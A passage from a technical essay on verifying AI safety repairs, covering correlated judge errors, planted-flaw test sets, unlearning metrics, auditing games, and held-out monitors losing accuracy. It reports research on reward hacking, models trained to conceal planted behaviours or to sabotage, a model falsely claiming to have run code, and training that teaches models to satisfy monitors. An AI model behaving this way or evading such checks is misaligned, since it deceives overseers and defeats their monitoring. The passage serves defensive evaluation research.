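$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

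At this correlation, adding judges cannot raise the number of effective votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Larger panels in other work did no better. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports 2.0 to 2.2 from 32 judges.

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. The panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed with one another, so the shared errors are probably not just defensible readings of ambiguous sentence pairs. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes,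 depending on the dataset.

Majority voting discards some of the information in a panel's answers. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, and its best single member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best member 84.2%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best model on 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When most judges share a mistake, they outvote the one who would have exposed it. Developers checking a repair can investigate even a lone objection, though this will raise more false alarms.

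### Changing the kind of evidence

Rewording a judge's instructions, the easiest way to get a "different" judge, achieves very little. When Kohli rephrased the prompt or reversed the order of the labels, the nine judges were still worth between 2.15 and 2.18 votes. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

Evidence on choosing a judge from another model family is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, and the panel beat every single judge. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs of judges all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real drop in correlation may not help much. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation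 between those errors, then:

$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term depends only on how often each judge errs. In their data, it made up about half of the total. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

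Judges from different companies can also have learned the same conventions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a panel of four models from different families was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 hard science questions. The paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors, each with a common cause, such as the habit of reporting a chemical energy per mole. The panel was never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, which by the rule of three is compatible with a unanimous error rate of up to about 0.6%.

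A worked solution from a textbook might have helped with the chemistry question, but a fifth model with the same habit would not have. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to factual claims. When a panel accepts a claim but its judges are likely to miss the same errors, the system sends the claim to be checked against source material. Similarly, the second method in the railway experiment was to run the program instead of having another person read the code.

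Developers should therefore vary the kind of evidence before adding more checks. If a heatmap revealed the flaw, the second check should probably be something like the pasting test. If a judging model revealed it, a test with a known correct answer or a person with access to the facts is a better candidate than another judge. The support for this rule comes mostly from software faults and question-answering, and much less from repaired models, so developers should, where possible, measure how often their own checks miss the same flaws.

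A second check that uses a different kind of evidence may still miss the same flaws. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models that answered in text with pairs of probes that read the same models' activations. After they adjusted for how often each accepted any claim, both members of a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims for text and 9.1% for probes. Almost all of this difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, and their errors were, if anything, slightly more correlated (0.28 against 0.25). The experiment did not pair a probe with a text answer, the combination a developer adding a second check would want to know about.

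### Estimating overlap from joint misses

To measure overlap, developers need flawed models, such as models with planted flaws, on which to run both checks. Suppose they have 40, and the original tool misses 12 of them while the new check misses 10. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compare the observed number of joint failures with the number that chance would produce:

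$$\text{expected joint misses} = \frac{12 \times 10}{40} = 3$$

If the two checks miss seven of the same models, that is about three standard deviations more than expected if their misses were independent. The new check catches 75% of all the flawed models but only 5 of the 12 that the tool missed, or 42%. The 42% is more useful to a developer whose tool has passed a repaired model, because they need to know how often the new check catches flaws the tool missed. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 12 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 72%.

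The result also depends on which flaws the 40 models contain. The same two methods had a positive covariance on one railway program and a negative covariance on the other. Ideally, the collection includes models on which a fix has failed.

Developers can detect some errors shared by two judges even without any known flaws. Gorbett and colleagues give both judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. The rate at which this happens is a minimum for their rate of joint errors. The true rate can be much higher, because the test misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one. For text answers, the method revealed between 30% and 78% of the joint errors on three of the datasets, after correction for the models'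 tendency to say yes.

### When a weaker check is the better buy

A second check only has to be good at finding what the first one misses. The tool described earlier misses 20% of old-form flaws and 90% of new-form ones, and it could be paired with either of two candidates. The first resembles the tool but is better, missing 10% of old-form flaws and 80% of new-form ones. The second misses every old-form flaw but only 40% of new-form ones. If the two forms are equally common, the first candidate is better on its own, missing 45% of flaws compared with 70% for the second. But the second is the better one to combine with the tool, because that pair misses 28% of flaws, while the tool and the first candidate together miss 37%.

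The weaker check is a bad choice if new-form flaws are rare. Once more than about 74% of failed fixes leave the flaw in its old form, even running the original tool again on fresh inputs works better than adding the weaker check. At 90%, two runs of the tool miss about 12%, while the tool and the weaker check together miss about 22%. The covariance is still negative at 90%, so a negative covariance alone does not justify a change of method.

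Littlewood and colleagues make the same point with their railway data, but their example is less convincing than the principle. They imagine a new program in which half of the faults involve route labels, and calculate that two rounds of testing would leave 19.2% of the faults, while one round of each method would leave 19.4%. They use average miss rates for the two classes of fault, which they acknowledge makes repeating one method look better than it is. Repeating the calculation with the sixteen individual faults gives 23.4% for two rounds of testing and 19.5% for one of each, so mixing the methods would leave fewer faults. Developers who estimate overlap from broad categories of flaw can expect the same bias in favour of repetition.

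With judging models, the choice also depends on what developers do when the judges disagree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers to 400 prompts with known correct choices. Three leading commercial models from different companies were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth only 1.4 effective votes. Five small, freely downloadable models were right about 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. Between a leading model and a small one, the average correlation was only 0.07. Putting these averages into the formula for joint errors gives rough figures for each kind of pair:

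| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6% |
| Two small models | 16% | 36% |
| One of each | 3.6% | 35% |

Two leading models make far fewer joint errors than two small ones, even though their errors are more correlated, because each errs much less often. Replacing one leading model with a small one lowers the joint errors further, even though the small model is wrong about four times as often. But the two models then disagree on about a third of the items instead of one in sixteen, and someone has to look into each disagreement. That may be worthwhile for a few hundred test cases after a safety repair, but it is probably impractical for every answer a model gives in use.

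If the judges vote and nobody investigates the disagreements, a weak judge is harder to justify. In the same experiment, a mixed panel of six leading and five small models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the leading models were hardly better than the small ones, and the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. These gaps amount to 7 items out of 400 and 10 out of 300, so neither is strong evidence alone. Li and colleagues found a similar benefit when they swapped at most two strong but redundant judges for lower-ranked ones, which made panels of five or seven more diverse and raised the accuracy of their votes by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

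## Testing a check on models whose flaws are known

All of these calculations need miss rates, and developers can measure a miss rate only on models whose flaws they already know. They therefore have to build test cases with *planted flaws*, which are flaws added to a model on purpose.

The procedure resembles the evaluation of a medical test. Developers train some models with the flaw and others without it, and someone who does not know which is which runs the check on all of them. The tester can then estimate the check's sensitivity and false-alarm rate and, by running a second check on the same models, how often both checks miss the flaw.

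Suppose a check catches 27 of 30 flawed models and raises a false alarm on one of 30 sound ones. Its estimated sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 98%. If half of all fixes succeed, a fix that passes the check has an estimated 91% chance of having worked, but uncertainty about the sensitivity alone means the chance could be anywhere from 78% to 98%. If the check had been tested on only ten flawed models and caught nine, the estimated sensitivity would still be 90%, but the interval would start at 55%.

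The sound models need the equivalent of a sham fix, which is the same amount of training as the flawed models get, on similar material that doesn't introduce the flaw. Otherwise a check can separate the two groups by detecting fine-tuning rather than the flaw.

### Sixty models with known training data

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built such a collection to test metrics for *unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Their planted flaw is knowledge of 400 questions and answers about invented authors, which a model could not have learned anywhere else. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, to produce 30 models that had been trained on these questions and answers and 30 that had not.

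The team varied the training material within each group so that a metric could not succeed by detecting a format. Each group has 30 models, one for each combination of three datasets, five learning rates and two stopping points. The models with the knowledge learned it from the original questions and answers, from paraphrases or from long biographies. Of the models without it, some were trained on none of this material, some on the same questions with wrong answers, and some on biographies of real celebrities.

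Dorna and colleagues then scored 12 metrics by how well they told the groups apart. ROUGE, a common measure of the overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, reached an AUROC of only 0.79. This means that when one model from each group was compared, the model not trained on the facts scored higher roughly one time in five. ROUGE makes this mistake because much of an answer is boilerplate. "Her father worked as a baker" shares five of its six words with "Her father worked as a florist" but gets the only fact wrong. *Truth Ratio*, which compares the model's probability for a correct answer with its probability for a similar wrong one, reached 0.95.

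An AUROC of 0.79 from two groups of 30 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.90, by a standard approximation. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 60 models share one base model and each pair of stopping points presumably comes from a single training run. The gap between 0.79 and 0.95 is probably real, but a gap of a few hundredths is too small to justify choosing one metric over another.

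None of these 60 models has undergone a fix, so the AUROC measures how well a metric detects the original flaw. To study residual flaws, Dorna and colleagues took about 400 models produced by various unlearning methods. Nobody knows how much knowledge remains in those models, so the team tested the metrics indirectly. For each metric, they kept only the models that had forgotten according to that metric, changed them, and measured again.

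One change was to compress the weights to four bits each. Compression adds no information, so if the measured knowledge rises, it was probably there already. The other was a relearning test, which briefly retrains the repaired model on the deleted material and compares it with a retrained reference model that never had the knowledge. If the metric's reading rises much faster in the repaired model, that model probably still held some knowledge that the metric failed to detect. A score of 1 means the reading rose no faster than in the reference. Truth Ratio scored 0.43, which for a single model would mean a rise 2.3 times as large as in the reference. The best metric overall was Extraction Strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. It scored 0.92 on separating the groups and 0.68 on relearning.

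### Copying internal states between models

All 12 of those metrics rely on a model's outputs. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) proposes a metric based on the model's internals, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). It requires the original model, which has learned the fact, a reference model retrained without it, and the repaired model. All three process the same question and answer, and the metric tracks the probability that the original model assigns to the answer's key words, such as "historical fiction".

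In stage 1, the original's internal state at one layer is replaced with the reference's state from the same layer, at the positions where the original predicts those words. The original's later layers then run as usual. Δ⁽¹⁾ is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the key words, and a large fall means that the original has information at that layer that the reference lacks. Layers where the fall is 0.05 or less are excluded from the calculation.

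Stage 2 repeats this with the repaired model's states and gives a second fall, Δ⁽²⁾. If the fix removed the information, the original should do as badly with these states as with the reference's. If the information is still there, the original's later layers can use it, and the probability hardly changes. The score for one question combines the layers *l*:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l \times \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{(2)}_l / \Delta^{(1)}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{(1)}_l}$$

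The clip function keeps each ratio between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased as thoroughly as in the reference), and layers that held more of the knowledge get more weight. A model's score is the average over questions.

Lee and colleagues give figures for one question and a model that had learned, through fine-tuning, to answer "I don't know". These are the values for every second layer from the seventh:

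| Layer | Fall with the reference's states | Fall with the repaired model's states | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

The drops in the reference column add up to 4.249, and those in the next column add up to 0.862, counting the negative value as zero. The score from these layers is therefore 0.862/4.249, or 0.20. With every qualifying layer included, it is 0.209. This means that about four fifths of the original model's information about this answer was still usable in the model that no longer gave it.

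Another internal check, the *logit lens*, gave the same model a score of 0.801 on the same question, which looks like a mostly successful repair. The logit lens uses the model's output layer to convert each layer's state directly into word probabilities. Lee and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can rotate or distort the internal states so that this fixed conversion no longer works, while the original model's later layers can still decode them. Two checks that both read internal states can therefore give opposite results for the same repair.

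### Good at separating groups, poor under relearning

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other metrics. They measured AUROC on 30 models trained with the target knowledge and 30 trained without it, and stability on 150 unlearned models from eight methods. Some of the results:

| Metric | AUROC | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
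| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction Strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| ROUGE | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Paraphrased Probability | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.899 |

On AUROC alone, UDS and Truth Ratio are too close to rank with 60 models. Under relearning they are far apart. If the metric's reading changes by Δ_rep in the repaired model and by Δ_ref in the reference, the stability score is:

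$$R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{rep}} - \Delta_{\text{ref}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{rep}}| + |\Delta_{\text{ref}}|}$$

For a single model whose reading moves in the same direction as the reference's, a score of 0.234 would mean that one reading moved about 7.5 times as far as the other. This formula penalises differences in both directions, whereas Dorna and colleagues penalised only a faster rise in the repaired model. The 0.234 therefore cannot be compared with their 0.43. But in both experiments, Truth Ratio was among the best metrics at distinguishing trained from untrained models and among the less stable ones after a fix. A developer who had calibrated it only on the 60 models would trust it far too much when checking a repair.

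Paraphrased Probability, the probability that a model gives to a reworded correct answer, shows the opposite pattern. Its values stay stable under relearning, but it is mediocre at detecting the knowledge. Because a metric that gave every model the same value would also be perfectly stable, both teams combine the detection and stability scores with a harmonic mean, which is low when either score is low.

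Each metric's stability score covers only the models that the metric passed, so different metrics are tested on different models, and a strict metric may have an easier set. The threshold for a pass also comes from the same 60 models used to calculate the AUROC. The UDS threshold of 0.77 best separates those models and will probably do slightly worse on others.

The results also depend on the kind of model. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 13 metrics and a model that answers questions about images. Truth Ratio separated the groups less well there (0.814) but scored 0.992 under relearning, and the best metric overall was BLEU, another measure of text overlap. A possible reason is that there was less knowledge to bring back. On the paper's composite forgetting score, a model that had learned the target facts got 0.687, close to the 0.696 of a reference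 model that had never seen them. Developers cannot assume that a metric's calibration in one setting holds in another.

### Auditing games

The metrics above test for a flaw the tester can name. After a fix, developers may also want to search more broadly, in case the flaw has taken a form nobody anticipated. An *auditing game* measures how well such a search works. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

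Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a language model whose hidden objective was reward hacking, or earning high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. Four attempts at one model give only a rough estimate of the detection rate (95% interval 19% to 99%), and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). They found that tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning.

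That conclusion did not hold up well on a larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They used either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess with one of two methods. Combining these options gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which has a helper model write many openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. No tool for reading the model's internals did as well.

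Collections like this also show which checks miss the same flaws. With chat alone, the agent found a habit of deferring to users' mistakes in 17 of 64 runs and a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60. When it could also read conversations from Petri, an automated auditor, it found the first in 41 runs and the second in 37. By the calculation used for the railway faults, two runs with chat alone would miss these behaviours 27% of the time on average, compared with 14.5% for one run of each kind and 15.4% for two runs with Petri. Most of the gain therefore comes from having Petri at all. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours to illustrate the contrast. Across all 14 behaviours, access to Petri lowered the success rate slightly, to 30.9%, partly because agents spent their time on its leads and neglected their own.

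Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark gives no false-alarm rate. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included benign models. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data. A human auditor received these and two benign versions, along with the results of an automated audit, and classified all five correctly within two hours. Random guessing would get all five right about once in 32 tries. But with so few models, the sensitivity could still be as low as 37% and the false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

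The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but summaries and averages over thousands of conversations hid it. The team compared the saboteurs with benign versions, which also misbehaved more than the Claude model that the public uses. If the team had compared them with the public model instead, the average scores would have exposed all three, and the automated audit would have seemed much better than it is.

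### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

Measuring a check's sensitivity to planted flaws is useful only if the check does about as well on the flaws developers actually face. Planted flaws could be easier to find, since fine-tuning on a narrow topic tends to leave distinctive traces inside a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. They could also be harder to find, because the people who plant them often train the model to conceal them, which rarely happens with natural flaws.

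*AuditBench* shows how much the method of planting matters. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which learned the behaviours from documents and had the milder training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool there beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The gap may be slightly inflated because the team developed its tools on 12 models with the milder training and included those models in the reported results. Developers who calibrate a check should plant each flaw in several ways and report the range of results, since an average hides the conditions under which the check fails.

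A more direct answer is to try the check on natural flaws as well, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They fine-tune a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small share of the adjustable weights. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form learns it, and a model without it mostly does not. If all the weights can change, both models learn it.

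The planted cases were five small models that misbehaved only when their instructions said that nobody would review the answers, each paired with a matched sound model. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models in any pair, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five. The natural case was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which occasionally claims to have run code that it has not run. Training 5% of its weights produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs.

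The method needs examples of the behaviour, which limits its use for discovering flaws but hardly matters after a fix, when developers know what they are looking for. Kane and colleagues tested few behaviours and say that they have not established error rates. Testers also can't be as sure which models are flawed when the flaws are natural as when they are planted. The evidence that Qwen does not lash out or recommend drugs is that a large automated search found no prompt that made it do so. If that search misses some kinds of prompt, the calibration will count some flawed models as sound.

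Partly repaired models matter most for verification, but they are the hardest test cases to obtain. Lee and colleagues partly approximated them by training models on some of the material. UDS was 0.153 for a 1B model that had missed 10% of the target facts and 0.496 for one that had missed half. For an 8B model, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. The score therefore tracks partial knowledge, but a model that never learned half of the facts is different from one that learned them all and then had a fix that hides them. In the second case, no training record shows how much knowledge is left. Developers have to use another check to decide, and that check's blind spots then affect the calibration. They can at least save their own failed fixes and run every new check on them, although these will include only failures that were eventually caught.

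The *AuditBench* models resemble botched repairs. After planting a behaviour, the team trained away one visible sign of it, the model's confession, and confirmed that the behaviour remained. Kane and colleagues tried their method on smaller versions of these models. Only 7 of 13 candidates showed their planted behaviour clearly enough to qualify, so it is worth confirming that a flaw has taken hold before using it to judge a check. Fine-tuning 10–20% of the adapter weights separated all seven from a sound model. However, the sound model was the original Qwen3-14B without comparable fine-tuning, so some of the difference may come from the extra training rather than the hidden behaviour.

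## Keeping a check out of training, and why it can still lose accuracy

A check's sensitivity, when measured on planted flaws, holds only for models like those in the test. If developers use the check to make the fix, the check partly shapes the repaired model, and the measured sensitivity may no longer apply. The usual precaution is a *held-out check*, which developers don't use to make the fix or to choose among versions of it. Keeping a check out takes more care than it seems, and the check can lose accuracy even when nobody has trained on it.

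### Four routes from a check into a fix

The most direct route is a penalty, such as the one Pahde and colleagues put on the ruler's influence. For language models, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A *monitor* scores each attempt for signs of the flaw, and developers subtract that score from the reward. Training against a monitor can teach a model to satisfy the monitor without removing the flaw. Developers can also train against a monitor by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* documents.

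Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems with a loophole that gave full reward for unsolved problems. They ran each experiment ten times, and most runs still ended in cheating despite penalties from probes and judging models. They also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70% or 90% accuracy, the simulated monitors did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A real monitor makes the same kinds of error repeatedly, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't. A blind spot that affects few cases before training can therefore matter a great deal afterwards.

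Developers can use a check more gently by filtering the training data, discarding the examples it flags and training on the rest. The model still learns from whatever the check let through, unlike in MacDermott's argument, where developers discard a whole model if it fails a final test. Wong and colleagues compared filters with penalties. To measure how training affected a probe, they ran the same answers through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. After training with a penalty, the scores were 0.24 lower on average in the trained model. Filtering produced no such gap, although some models still learned to cheat. When judging models served as the check instead of a probe, filtering brought no benefit.

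Training can damage a check even when the fix works. In the same study, a probe built from examples of this loophole suppressed the cheating, but in seven new training runs its scores for identical text fell by 0.32. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have had no reason to distrust the probe.

Developers can also leave a check out of training and then use it to choose between versions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a model's score on an honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the design of the probes in the training objective. The honesty test played no part in training, but the researchers used its 100 questions both to pick the best version from a 30-step run and to report the result. If 30 versions were all as honest as the original and their scores varied independently,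 the best would still score about 0.57 on average. Selection therefore probably inflates the gain but is unlikely to explain all of it. In a parallel experiment on harmful answers, the team chose a version using one set of prompts and tested it on another, which avoids most of the problem.

Finally, a check may depend on the fix because it resembles something that developers trained on. In three training runs against one judging model, Wong and colleagues measured three other companies' judges that had no part in training. On cheating answers, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and the other three judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The intervals are wide (12% to 48% for the judge that lost least), and all the judges received the same instructions, which may explain part of the shared loss. The judges had performed about equally well before training, so testing them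 then would not have revealed the problem. A looser resemblance can also affect a check. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on a model's final outputs alone can change the written reasoning that a separate monitor reads.

### One check in training and five held out

Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested in 2026 how training against one check affects others of different kinds. The team trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python functions. The reward depended on a single visible test, so the model could cheat by writing code that produced the expected answer without solving the problem. Apart from a small penalty for length, the reward was:

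$$\text{reward} = \text{test result} - \lambda \times \text{suspicion score}$$

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the suspicion score runs from 0 to 1. In most runs λ was 1 or 0.5, or rose from 0 to 1 during training.

Six checks could supply the suspicion score. Four came from two judging models, a weaker one with an AUROC of 0.9 on sample cheats and a stronger one with 0.99. Each judge had two versions, one that read only the model's answer and one that also read its reasoning. The other two were probes, one for deception in general and one for cheating on these problems. In each run the team trained against one check and held out the other five. They ran the probes on the original model's activations while it processed the trained model's text, so any loss of probe accuracy came from changes in the text, not from changes in the trained model's internal representations.

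The team measured how well a check separates cheating from honest work with *d′* ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of the two groups in standard deviations:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheating}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sigma}$$

If both sets of scores follow bell curves of width σ, the difference between a random cheating score and a random honest one has a mean of *d′*σ and a standard deviation of √2 σ. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so:

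$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. A *d′* of 0 means that the check is guessing.

In one run, the team trained against the weaker judge that read both reasoning and answer. The stronger judge, which read the same material but was not used in training, fell from a *d′* of 3.75 to 1.25, or from an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.810. At a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, and assuming the scores follow bell curves, that means catching about 35% of the cheating instead of 98%, a larger decline than the change in AUROC suggests. Other held-out checks fell to chance. The stronger judge still gave cheating high scores, but its scores for honest work had risen, so testing it only on known cheats would not have revealed the decline.

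The team presented that run as a case study, so it may be extreme. For the averaged results, they also trained control models with no monitor in the reward. Most checks lost a little accuracy there too, probably because the models cheated more as training went on and their answers drifted away from the examples used to choose the checks. The team subtracted this loss from the other results. After this correction, training against a probe clearly lowered the *d′* of all the judging models, and training against the weaker judge lowered the probes' *d′*. But training against the stronger judge made most of the held-out checks better at separating cheating from honest work.

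That last result makes it hard for developers to decide whether to use their best check in training or keep it for verification. The stronger judge was very hard to satisfy without honest work, and Wong and colleagues likewise found that more capable judges kept more of their accuracy when used as monitors. This favours putting the best check into training, but that leaves only weaker checks for verification. In the Aether runs where cheating did earn slightly lower scores from the stronger judge, the weaker judge's scores fell at least as much. Those declines were small, so they are little evidence of what would happen if the stronger judge failed badly.

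These results come from a few dozen runs with one model and one task. The averages leave out runs in which cheating never exceeded 10%, so they describe what happens to checks when the flaw becomes established, and omit many of the cases where training against the monitor worked. Some held-out checks lost more accuracy than the check used in training, and the team could not explain why. The experiment shows that a held-out check can lose accuracy, but it is too small to predict which ones will. The team did not test whether checks that miss the same flaws before a fix also lose accuracy together after it, so developers cannot assume that overlap measured before a fix predicts which checks will fail together later.

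### Training on a text classifier or on a probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found one case where probes stayed more accurate when developers used probes in training than when they kept all probes out. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. A scorer then identified the least and most toxic reply to each comment. *Preference training* made replies like the least toxic one more likely and replies like the most toxic one less likely. The scorer was a text classifier, a single probe or an average of ten probes. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

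| Scorer for the training pairs | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of probes retrained after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that ranking replies by probe scores encourages the model to preserve the internal differences that the probes measure. They did not test this explanation. The pattern did not appear when the model instead learned to imitate toxic comments under a penalty from the probe. In that training, held-out probes scored about 0.95 with or without the penalty.

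The comparison is flawed because the classifier that ranked the training pairs also measured the final toxicity. Its 11% is therefore partly a result of optimising for the measure, and a gap of three or four replies in 100 would be weak evidence in any case. The same classifier also supplied the labels for training and evaluating every probe. If training on the classifier made its verdicts less reliable, the probes would be marked wrong whenever they were right and the classifier was wrong. Some of the fall to 0.866 could then be due to errors in the labels. Human labels for the final replies would have settled the question.

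The researchers ran each condition with a single random seed and call their results noisy. Toxic replies were also scarce by the end. An AUROC of 0.866 from 11 toxic and 89 harmless replies would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. Scarcity may also explain why retrained probes did worse than the old ones in the classifier condition, because a successful fix leaves few examples of the flaw for training a new probe.

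### Resetting thresholds and refitting probes

Some of the accuracy a check loses is easy to recover. Suppose a check has a *d′* of 3 and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, so it catches 91% of flawed cases. Training then lowers the scores of flawed and sound cases alike by two standard deviations. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the cases has not changed, but at the old threshold the check catches only 26% of flawed cases. If developers lower the threshold by two standard deviations, it catches 91% again.

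*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes a real case of this kind. The researchers took models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them against a fixed probe for harmfulness. The penalty fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe's scores had dropped for both harmful and harmless text, and the average for harmful text had fallen below the fixed threshold. New probes could still separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, about the same as before training. The Aether results suggest something similar. Suspicion scores for cheating tended to fall together across checks more than the separation did, so a held-out check with a new threshold could still be useful. The team is unsure how much to rely on this comparison.

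Developers can reset a threshold for a given false-alarm rate using only sound outputs from the repaired model. To measure how many flawed outputs the check then catches, they also need outputs known to be flawed. Hidden tests could supply both kinds in the programming task. For flaws such as dishonesty, someone has to label the outputs, and the labels should not come from the monitor used in training.

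A new threshold is not enough when the model's internal representations have changed direction, which can happen in ordinary training even when the objective includes no check. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fixed at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714 as the model trained on a coding reward. A probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

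The same work describes a repair for the probe that requires no labels. Developers run identical text through the old and the new model and fit a matrix **M** and a vector **c** that translate the new activations into the old ones:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{old}} \approx \mathbf{M}\,\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} + \mathbf{c}$$

They then apply the old probe to the translated activations. This restored the probe's performance in all nine cases, whereas a pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Translation cannot recover information that the model no longer stores. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* also reports this kind of loss, in cases where newly trained probes did worse too. A developer who gets a weak result from an old probe should therefore train a new one before concluding that the flaw, or the information behind it, is gone.

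### Whether to train against detectors at all

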